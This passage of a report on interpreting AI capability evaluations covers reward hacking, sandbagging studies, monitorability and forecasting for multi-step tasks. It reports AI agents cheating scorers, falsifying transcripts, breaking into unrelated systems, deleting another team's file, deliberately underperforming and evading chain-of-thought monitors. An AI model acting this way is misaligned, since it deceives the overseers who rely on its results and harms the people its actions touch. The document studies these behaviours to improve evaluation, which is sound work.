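Righetti adds that other people may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. If so, the exam score was an early sign of what novices could do with the model as those tools improve.

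The score may be better evidence about experts than about novices, because experts can describe a failed experiment about as precisely as an exam question does. So a high score probably matters more for a threshold about skilled teams than for one about novices, though this is an inference.

### When the model fools the scorer

Computer programs grade many tests of long tasks, and a model can sometimes pass without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. This is a problem for anyone who defines ability by outcomes, because the recorded outcome is a success.

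METR measures models by their time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time. It normally counts cheating as failure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways.

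| How METR treated runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A model's measured success rate depends on how the tester counts cheating. In an invented example, a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times, and passes by cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts the cheating as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if those four runs are left out.

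The 11.3-hour figure is useful to a customer who wants to know how long a task they can give the model and expect it to do properly half the time. It may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have completed some of the tasks it cheated on if it had tried to do them honestly. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

The figure of more than 270 hours instead measures how long a task can be before the model's work passes the scorer less than half the time, by whatever means. This is an outcome measure, but passing the scorer isn't the outcome that matters. A criminal who asks a model for a program needs one that works, and gains nothing if the model only gets a broken program past a test.

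Excluding the runs with cheating comes closest to the conditional account of ability, which discards runs that weren't attempts at the task. But it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. The figure may also be too high. Rogero's overview suggests that models may cheat more severely when stuck. If that happened here, METR discarded runs mostly on tasks the model couldn't do.

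METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and it treats all measurements above 16 hours with its current tasks as unreliable. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

All three figures also depend on METR catching the cheating. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both human inspection and judging by models can be unreliable. Its tasks contain planted loopholes, so a program can detect when a model uses one. If METR missed some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, those runs count as successes, and even 11.3 hours is too high.

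### How often models cheat

Some models cheat far more often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the company's definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing boundaries. One agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The figures below for Anthropic's models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

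| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates describe propensity, and only on Gray Swan's tasks. AISI counted cheating on cyber tasks, over 475 runs per model, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The two sets cover different models and tasks, so they don't show whether cheating is becoming rarer. They are most useful for deciding how closely to check a model's successes. A high score deserves much more suspicion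 if the model cheats in half its runs than if it cheats in one run out of a hundred.

### Whether cheating shows a dangerous skill

Suppose an examiner asks Ana to open a lock, and she takes the key from the examiner's pocket. This shows nothing about her skill with locks, but a bank that wants to know whether she could rob it may learn more from this than from watching her pick the lock.

A success achieved by cheating may tell testers very little about dangerous skills. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, a nonprofit, told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly and hacked the environment in 88% of its runs. Those hacks are no evidence of skill at chess, and they aren't strong evidence of skill at hacking, since the designers had left the game's files within the model's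 reach.

More capable models don't consistently cheat more. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that AISI found no relation between cheating and ability and that its researchers blame developers' training techniques. Rogero lists conflicting results from elsewhere, including two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though some developers' models were exceptions, and one in which more capable models cheated less. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of any model Gray Swan tested and completed every test on AISI's hardest cyber range.

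But some cheating requires the skill the tester is worried about. AISI's definition of cheating includes attacking unrelated systems, which is a cyber attack whatever the motive. The Hugging Face break-in began as cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how ExploitGym, the benchmark they were taking, calculated their scores. According to Epoch AI, ExploitGym gives credit only to models that attack a program through the flaw the task specifies. That rule is sensible for measuring one skill, but a real attacker would use any flaw that worked. A tester who looked only at the agents' scores would have missed the break-in, which was the most dangerous thing they did.

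Testers need to look at how hard an exploit was before deciding what it shows about a model. Editing an unprotected file shows very little, even if the model does it in most of its runs, but breaking through serious security once proves that the model can do it. METR has good reason to count both as failures when it estimates a time horizon. A company checking its model against a cyber threshold should read through those failed runs and count the serious break-ins as successes.

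For thresholds about models escaping oversight, the exploit is even closer to what people fear. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. The falsification in these cases was aimed at the automated scorer, not people. But Google's stealth level concerns a model's ability to get around oversight, and an agent that can falsify the record of its own actions has some of that ability, whether the target is a scorer or a person.

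## What a failure on a test shows

A genuine success on a test shows that a model can reach the outcome, but a failure shows only that the model didn't reach it this time, with the instructions, tools and computing power it was given. It might succeed with better tools or more time.

Companies often want to draw a stronger conclusion, called an inability claim, that the model can't achieve the outcome and so doesn't need the safeguards. That claim covers every prompt someone might write, every tool they might connect, every budget they might spend and every later modification of the model, but testers can try only a few of these.

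### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model fails a task 100 times in a row under identical conditions, and the attempts are independent. The highest success rate p that fits this result, by the usual 95% standard, solves

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

which makes p about 3%. That sounds reassuring, but a model with exactly that success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next 100 attempts. Testers therefore need to make many more attempts than the attacker they are worried about. After only ten failures, p could be as high as 26%.

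How much a failure shows depends on how often a model with the ability would fail the same test. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and uses a crude set-up in which a model with the ability would still fail 60% of the time. A failure lowers the tester's estimate to (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1), or 37.5%. In a better set-up, where a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate to about 9%. Ten more runs of the crude test add no evidence if the same fault makes them all fail.

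How much a failure shows depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. OpenAI aims to get as much out of a model as the attacker in its threat scenario could. It uses the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. If it plans to release a model's weights, it may also train the model further on the task, as an attacker could. Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model could do in use.

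OpenAI's decision process gives that lower bound a lot of weight. If a model stays below the warning scores the company chose for its automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model hasn't reached the threshold and recommend no further action. This is reasonable only if the warning scores are far enough below the dangerous level to allow for abilities the tests missed.

A claim that a model can't do something can be limited to a particular actor, because thresholds specify one. A novice who can only type into a chatbot can't retrain the model, so testers who want to rule out help for that novice can leave retraining out of their tests, as long as the company keeps the weights secure. Once the weights are public, the claim has to cover whatever anyone does with them for as long as copies exist.

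Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict tests also do harm, because they restrict useful models and may lead people to stop trusting the tests before a real danger appears.

### Five ways to score zero

Suppose an examiner returns to find Ana's lock still shut. She may have declined because she thought the request improper. The lock may have been broken, or she may have run out of time. She may not know how to open it, or she may know how and not want the examiner to find out. Her outcome score is zero in all five cases.

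| Cause of the failure | What the run usually looks like | What might change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines, or does a harmless version of the task | A version of the model that doesn't refuse |
| Formatting or tool fault | Good work in the wrong format, a crash, a missing file or a faulty scorer | Repairing the fault and running the task again |
| Too little computation | The run stops at its limit while the model is still working | A larger budget or more attempts |
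| Missing skill | The model misunderstands something difficult about the task | Further training, if anything |
| Deliberate underperformance | Ordinary-looking mistakes | Training the model on the task |

AISI's researchers discuss some of these causes in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Agent tests depend on a lot of software, and a bug in any of it can make a task unsolvable. A pass rate alone also doesn't show how many more tasks the model could solve after further engineering work. AISI increasingly supplements its pass rates with analysis of transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did during its runs.

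Refusals are the easiest cause of failure to check, because a company can run the same test on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives results for both versions on new biology tests. On a cell-entry screening test, the ordinary Astra scored 0.42 and the low-refusal version 0.45, against a warning score of 0.75. On a test of predicting how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve, where lower scores are better, the ordinary version scored 13.13 and the low-refusal version 12.58, against a warning score of 9.40. Reducing refusals closed about 9% of the gap to the warning score on the first test and 15% on the second. Most of Astra's shortfall on these tests therefore has another cause, though the scores don't show whether it is a missing skill.

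SecureBio, which also tested Astra, used a different correction, leaving out the questions the model refused. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 46 of the other 80 correctly. Its raw score is 46% and its corrected score is 57.5%. The correction assumes the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which may be wrong if those were the hardest ones.

Faulty tests are harder to notice. While testing Astra on SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark for finding software flaws, OpenAI found that the public scorer couldn't reliably identify which flaw a model had found. This capped the score any model could get, however good it was. OpenAI improved the scoring by having another agent examine the model's whole run. It also retired a set of questions about AI research after a review found that some were impossible to solve under the test's conditions. Nineteen days after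 publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's results on a medical benchmark because it had misconfigured the test.

A score of zero can be weak evidence about a model's abilities, as a protein-binding test from the same card shows. Each problem had five candidates and one right answer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, while Astra, which is more capable in most areas, scored 0.0%, as did its refusal-free version. When a newer model does worse than its predecessor, testers have reason to suspect the test. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had worked out from a label in the test's files that only one candidate was right. This clue should have helped them, so it doesn't explain the zero. OpenAI retired the test.

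### Sorting failures by reading them

METR's 2024 *autonomy evals guide* sets out a procedure for this. Testers read the model's failed runs on practice tasks and fix what they can. They then run the model on the real tasks and correct any easily fixable failures that still turn up, which METR calls spurious.

A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability, and a small amount of training or a software fix would remove it. For example, the model might respond that it has no internet access when it does, or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. Such mistakes tend to recur in the same form, and an attentive person without expertise could spot them. If the model fails because it misapplies a difficult technical concept, there is no obvious fix, so the tester counts the failure as real. Some failures are harder to classify, such as when an agent runs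 out of budget because it checks every step. Telling it to hurry might help on that task but cause careless mistakes on the next.

According to METR, a tester who mistakes a spurious failure for a real one makes the model look weaker than it is, and the reverse mistake makes it look stronger. For example, if a model passes 40 of 100 tasks and the tester judges 30 of the 60 failures to be spurious, counting those 30 as successes gives a score of 70%. If the tester instead repairs the faults and runs those tasks again, perhaps only 15 will succeed, for a score of 55%. Running them again takes more work, but it checks the tester's judgement.

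Testers often run out of time before they finish this work. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do it within a month. When it tested early versions of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, modest changes to the scaffold improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when its access ended. METR therefore couldn't confidently set an upper limit on what the models could do. Release schedules are now so short that the same problem is likely to recur unless testers get access during development or automate more of the reading.

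Even a careful reader of transcripts can misjudge why an agent failed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes tests of agents on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. One agent, Model E, hit its limit on tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, in about 81% of the tasks it failed. A substantially larger budget hardly improved its success rate, though anyone sorting the transcripts would have blamed most of the failures on too little computation. The tasks Model E could solve, mostly from an easier benchmark, rarely took more than 2.5 million tokens, and its progress had slowed long before that.

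Model E was probably stuck on most of the tasks it failed, and kept using tokens because it had no instruction to stop. Ben would look much the same if he were still trying to open an unfamiliar lock when his time ran out. The transcript shows where a run ended and suggests why, but the tester can check that cause only by removing it and running the test again.

### What more effort recovers

Other experiments have found larger gains from bigger budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its final score, then plotted average scores against tokens. The gains from larger budgets were substantial on some benchmarks and small on others. The paper cautions that a small gain is specific to the set-up tested, and that other scaffolds or tools might produce a larger one. Its main figures also combine runs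 in which the model saw the score for each answer with runs in which it didn't. A real attacker may or may not get such feedback, depending on how soon the result of an attempt is visible.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared budgets on two security benchmarks. On Cybench, agents solved more tasks when they had more money or tokens to spend. On BOTS v1, which tests defensive investigation, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with roughly a tenth of the tokens the DeepSeek agents used. Agents that spent more on BOTS v1 were often running extra searches after they had missed the clue that mattered.

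Cybench success rose with the budget in one set of experiments but hardly changed for Model E in another, so a tester can't use earlier results to predict how much a larger budget will improve a new model's score. The useful check is to increase the new model's budget until its score stops rising, though a better scaffold may still raise it further.

Further training can recover more capability than a bigger budget does. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on synthetic examples of agents solving security tasks, then tested it on the benchmark NYU CTF Bench.

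| Model | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-14B | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| After further training | 7.7% | 9.6% |

Training nearly quadrupled the first-attempt score, while a second attempt added only one or two percentage points. A developer who tested only the original version would have reported that the model almost always failed, but anyone who downloaded it could have trained it to succeed almost four times as often. The trained model still failed more than nine tasks in ten, and nothing in the results suggests that training on this scale would make a weak model perform like an expert.

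### Models that hide a skill

The last cause in the table is the hardest to identify, because a model that fails on purpose may produce a transcript that looks like an honest failure. This is called sandbagging, and OpenAI lists it among its research categories. Researchers can't easily study naturally occurring cases, since they would first have to know which models were sandbagging, so they build models that hide a skill and then try to recover it.

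In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which performed well when the prompt contained a password and imitated a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. A few good demonstrations of the task were often enough to restore it completely, and training on one locked skill could unlock others, even ones with a different password. Training that only rewarded correct answers, without demonstrations, also often worked, but less reliably.

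AISI's December 2025 auditing game was a tougher version that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. One team prepared a set of models, only some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to work out which ones they were but couldn't do so reliably. Changing the prompts didn't reliably recover the hidden ability either. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models to full performance, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so an improvement after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

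The threshold determines how much it matters whether training revealed a hidden skill or taught a new one. An outcome definition can ignore the difference when the concern is what criminals could do with a copy of the weights, since they benefit equally either way. But the difference is crucial when the concern is whether the model can escape human control, because a model that has deceived its testers once may deceive them again.

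The researchers in the recovery experiments also had someone who could do the task correctly, which testers of dangerous models may not have. Nobody can write a demonstration of a weapon that doesn't exist or an attack that no expert has thought of. In those cases, testers can only reward successes, and if the model never succeeds in training, they have nothing to reward. An ability that a model hid for reasons of its own might also be harder to recover than one that researchers had trained it to show only when given a password.

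Reading the transcripts doesn't settle whether a model failed on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could underperform on tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI found this in adversarial tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, so the result doesn't show that Astra tends to do this. If a model does deliberately underperform, OpenAI's framework proposes either using an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or making a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score. For instance, if a model passes 30% of its tasks and fails another 20% in suspicious ways, a cautious company could treat its score as 50%. That estimate would still miss any deliberate failures that don't look suspicious.

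### "Cannot rule out"

A company that takes these limits seriously will often be unable to say that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and companies now say so in some of the most important announcements about AI models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 7 August that, after a few days of testing, the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks, a conclusion OpenAI had reached the night before.

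OpenAI announced that, given the test results and expert assessments, it could no longer claim that Astra was unable to carry out the attacks described in the threshold, though it did not claim that Astra could. Normally a company waits for evidence that a model is dangerous, but OpenAI acted because it lacked good evidence that Astra was safe. It tightened security around its more capable models, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

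The framework gives little guidance about this intermediate position. After testing, OpenAI can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or investigate further. If a model is at the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework doesn't make clear whether OpenAI should also halt development of a model that might be at that level. OpenAI paused part of the work and investigated further, which seems a sensible reading, but a company under more commercial pressure could read the same text as allowing it to continue.

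Further tests resolved the uncertainty, and on 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI relied on the benchmark results and on tests in which its own security experts set Astra to work on widely used, well-defended software. According to the system card, the experts supervised for safety and checked the results but weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could use the internet and divide its work among up to 64 subordinate agents.

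Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack. It succeeded against the official release after another 12 hours. It took no more than 12 hours in total to succeed against an operating system. If OpenAI had stopped the browser test after a day, it would have recorded a failure, and the transcript would have shown plenty of activity but no working attack.

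The security company Irregular also tested Astra, in environments sealed off from the public internet. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's hardest set of real software and hardware targets, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category. Someone who saw only these results could reasonably have concluded that Astra fell short of the threshold.

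OpenAI's successes still count despite Irregular's failures, because the two used different targets and conditions, and one working attack on a well-defended browser shows that Astra is capable of such an attack. The failures matter for a different part of the threshold, which requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI has publicly described successes against a browser, the browser engine in its benchmarks and an operating system. To decide whether Astra could attack "many" such systems, OpenAI had to judge how far these successes would extend to software it hadn't tested. It erred on the side of caution, though it warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems.

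OpenAI can't resolve the uncertainty in a comparable way for biology, because it can't safely stage the harm. Its evidence about the Critical level for biology consists largely of failures on stand-in tests such as the cell-entry screen. OpenAI says the warning scores for the new tests are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The scores alone therefore can't show whether Astra is well below the threshold for biology or the tests are poor substitutes for the danger.

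### What written reasoning leaves out

Much of the value of transcripts comes from the reasoning that models write before they answer, known as the chain of thought. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, developers who train a model to reason reward it for good final answers and mostly don't reward or punish the steps it writes on the way. The steps may therefore reveal things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. A tester who finds "I should get this one wrong" in the reasoning has evidence that the model failed on purpose, which a score alone could not provide.

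But a model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its answer, and the more it can do without writing, the less its transcript shows. AISI tested this with mathematics problems that models had to answer without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, while the earlier models AISI had tested managed only problems that would take about six. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but even a rough sevenfold increase is large for one generation of models.

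AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists this result as one of several signs that the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra also had more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there.

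The trend seems likely to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text, before any training in reasoning, are also better at solving problems without written steps. Developers have been improving text prediction for years because it makes models better at nearly everything, so they are unlikely to stop just to keep the reasoning readable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model.

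Hard tasks still offer some protection. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that the model may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. But if a model can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything down, there are already many such tasks. Deciding to fail a test also probably takes far less thought than passing it.

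Blank or misleading reasoning hurts testers most when they are trying to explain a failure. A working attack on a browser is just as convincing if the model's reasoning is blank, but a wrong answer could come from a missing skill or from a model that chose to fail. Testers then need methods that don't depend on the model's account of itself. Training the model on the task is the best of these so far, since it can bring back a hidden skill even when nobody has found signs of hiding in the transcript.

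## Predicting the next model when a task has many steps

Even after testers establish that a model can't complete a dangerous task, they need to know whether its successor will, because new models arrive every few months and safeguards take time to build. Many threat scenarios involve a long series of steps, and a model can improve a great deal on such tasks while its rate of completing the whole task stays close to zero.

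### Ten steps in a row

Say a task has n steps, a model completes each one with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the whole task is p^n. For ten steps:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.85 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed, and each new generation of models halves the failure rate per step. If the first generation completes 40% of steps, the next three complete 70%, 85% and 92.5%. The chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.01% to 3%, then 20%, then 46%. A tester who ran each generation 20 times would almost certainly see no successes from the first and probably none from the second. The third would succeed about four times, so the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly even though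 the models had improved steadily at each step.

Small improvements are also hard to detect from completion rates alone. If a model raises people's success on each step of a ten-step task from 80% to 85%, completion rises only from 11% to 20%. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each arm to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Active Site's trial had 76 people in one arm and 77 in the other, and its most suggestive result was that the model arm led at nearly every intermediate step.

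Measuring the steps directly takes fewer people. Detecting the same improvement would take about 900 attempts at individual steps in each arm. Ninety people per arm would be enough if everyone tried all ten steps, each from a prepared starting point, and each person's attempts were independent of each other.

### What a failure costs

The formula p^n assumes that the model gets only one try at each step. If a model with p = 0.80 can try each step up to three times and keeps its progress when it fails, it completes each step with probability 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%, and a ten-step task 92% of the time. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, it has a 29% chance of completing the task in three attempts.

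*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that what a run of failures can prove depends on how much progress the agent keeps after each failure. In one example, testers place an agent at the start of each of four steps, ten times per step, and all 40 attempts fail. The testers want 97.5% confidence that someone using the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the start of the task, the 40 failures support that claim for someone who makes up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps all its progress, they support it only for up to ten attempts.

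A cyber attacker who fails to break into one computer usually still has access to the previous one, while a novice in a laboratory may have to start again with a new sample. So the same record of failures is probably less reassuring for cyber attacks than for biology.

The formula also assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose a model has a 0.95 chance of success at each step in half of its runs and a 0.65 chance in the other half. The average is still 0.80, but the model completes all ten steps 31% of the time instead of 11%, because its successes cluster in the better runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one hidden factor decides whether every step succeeds. If that factor is favourable 10% of the time, a two-step task succeeds 10% of the time, whereas independent steps would give 1%. A tester who multiplies average step rates can therefore greatly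 underestimate the danger.

### Are the jumps real?

Machine-learning researchers have argued about sudden improvements for years. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which appear suddenly once language models pass a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples.

The following year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied, in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the models. If a test accepts only an exact answer of several words, every word has to be right, so the score behaves like p^n. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the results with continuous measures, such as the probability a model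 gave to the right answer, and found mostly smooth improvement, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

Later researchers found jumps in ability that appear under several different measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models saved at different points in training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. It scored them by accuracy, the probability they gave to the correct choice, and the squared error in their probabilities. All three scores improved sharply once the models' error at predicting ordinary text fell below a certain level.

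*Evidence of Phase Transitions* found that several continuous measures of small models, including the length of the words they produced, changed suddenly at the same time. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that were learning addition from different random starting points. Even on a continuous measure, their results fell into clusters instead of spreading out evenly. If that also happens in large models, a developer could know the size of its next model and still not know whether the model would score above or below a sudden jump in performance.

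Part of the dispute is about what counts as a jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises a rule that recognises a jump only if the total improvement across a series of models is more than 100 times the median improvement from one model to the next. If four successive models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain would be 85 points and the median step 10, so the ratio would be only 8.5. Most people would still call the last step a jump. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

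The scoring explanation is less reassuring than it sounds for dangerous capabilities, because a program either breaks into a computer or doesn't, and a better measure won't make that harm arrive more gradually. But if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a task, testers who measure its steps can see the danger coming. If their critics are right, a step may itself go from nearly impossible to easy within one generation of models, and measuring steps gives less warning. The evidence for such jumps comes largely from small models and short test questions, so it is hard to know how common they are in agents working through long tasks.

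### Starting the model halfway

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used partial progress to estimate success rates too low to measure directly. In their milestone method, testers divide a task into subtasks that a model must complete in order. They start the model at the beginning of each subtask, as though it had already finished the earlier ones, and measure how often it succeeds. They then multiply these rates to estimate how often the model would complete the whole task.

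*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating* gives an example with two milestones, each of which a model passes one time in 20, so it completes the whole task once in 400 attempts. If testers run the complete task 100 times, about 95 runs end at the first milestone and provide almost no information about the second. There is also a 78% chance that no run succeeds. If testers instead run each milestone 100 times, they use roughly the same computing power, and the variance of their estimate is 9.5 times lower.

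Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, 2024) tested the method on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete, and compared its estimates with the real success rates. When they counted a run as successful only if the model passed every milestone in the prescribed order, the estimates agreed with the real rates on nine tasks. When they judged runs only by the final answer, the estimates were too low, and on seven tasks the real rate lay outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval.

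The models had found ways to succeed that the milestones didn't allow for. Some guessed an intermediate result, and one solved a speed problem in marathons per hour when the testers expected kilometres per hour. The milestone method measures the chance of succeeding by one chosen route, so it puts a process definition inside a test of outcomes. An attacker can use any route, so the method makes a model look safer than it is. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* describes the method as suitable for tasks with one obvious order, such as downloading software, creating a Bitcoin wallet and then generating an address.

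Preparing the starting point can also distort the result. On one task, the models solved the first milestone poorly, and testers who started the second milestone from those solutions got a very low estimate. Starting from a solution written by a person raised the estimate for the whole task to 4.3%, although the real rate was 1%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues similarly assume that an agent in real use won't do better at a step than it did from the prepared starting point, but they can't check this with their tests.

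When a model couldn't pass a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues measured how much expert help it needed. The model proposed several next actions, ranked by the probability it assigned to each, and an expert chose the first one that would make progress. If the expert chose the action in position i, the researchers multiplied the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

Even when the first suggestion is right, this factor is 1/2. A model that needed no help through ten actions would therefore get an estimated success rate of (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the real success rates. They judged the method unreliable for safety decisions. Its record of where an expert had to step in could still help testers find the hard parts of a task.

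### Counting steps in a simulated attack

AISI's cyber ranges let an agent choose its own actions from the start and measure how far it gets. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published further results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

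The last column below gives each model's calculated chance of completing all 32 steps, assuming that the steps are equally hard and that a failed step ends the run. This chance is p^32, where p is the per-step success rate that would produce the model's observed average number of steps.

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks | Completion rate if all steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
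| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 80% |

The step counts gave some warning. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, got through about 11 steps, roughly as many as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that came out the following June. Anthropic's models then reached 16 steps in February and 22 in April, when AISI saw the first complete attacks. The number of complete attacks was zero for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so that measure alone gave no reason to expect three out of ten from the next model.

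But the counts didn't show when complete attacks would begin. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Kimi K3 averaged 17 and finished once. The calculated rate is also higher than the measured rate in every row with a known number of completions. With only ten runs per model, chance may explain some of the gap. Other possible explanations are that the hardest steps come late in the sequence or that the agents ran out of tokens before the end. AISI found that Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

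Partial scores have the opposite weakness when a late step is much harder than the rest. ExploitBench gives credit for progress through the stages of building a software attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage on any of the 41 tasks. The best models reached it on 20 tasks on average. A company that saw the score rise from 24% to 32% might overestimate how close Kimi K3 was to a complete attack.

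### Finding the step that stops the model

Two models with the same chance of completing a ten-step task can have very different prospects. Suppose one completes each step 80% of the time, and the other completes each of nine steps 99% of the time and the remaining step only 12% of the time. Both complete the task about 11% of the time. If developers raise the second model's weak step to 60%, it will complete the task about 55% of the time. If they make the other nine steps perfect instead, its completion rate will rise by only about one percentage point. To forecast the next model, testers need to know which step holds the current one back and why.

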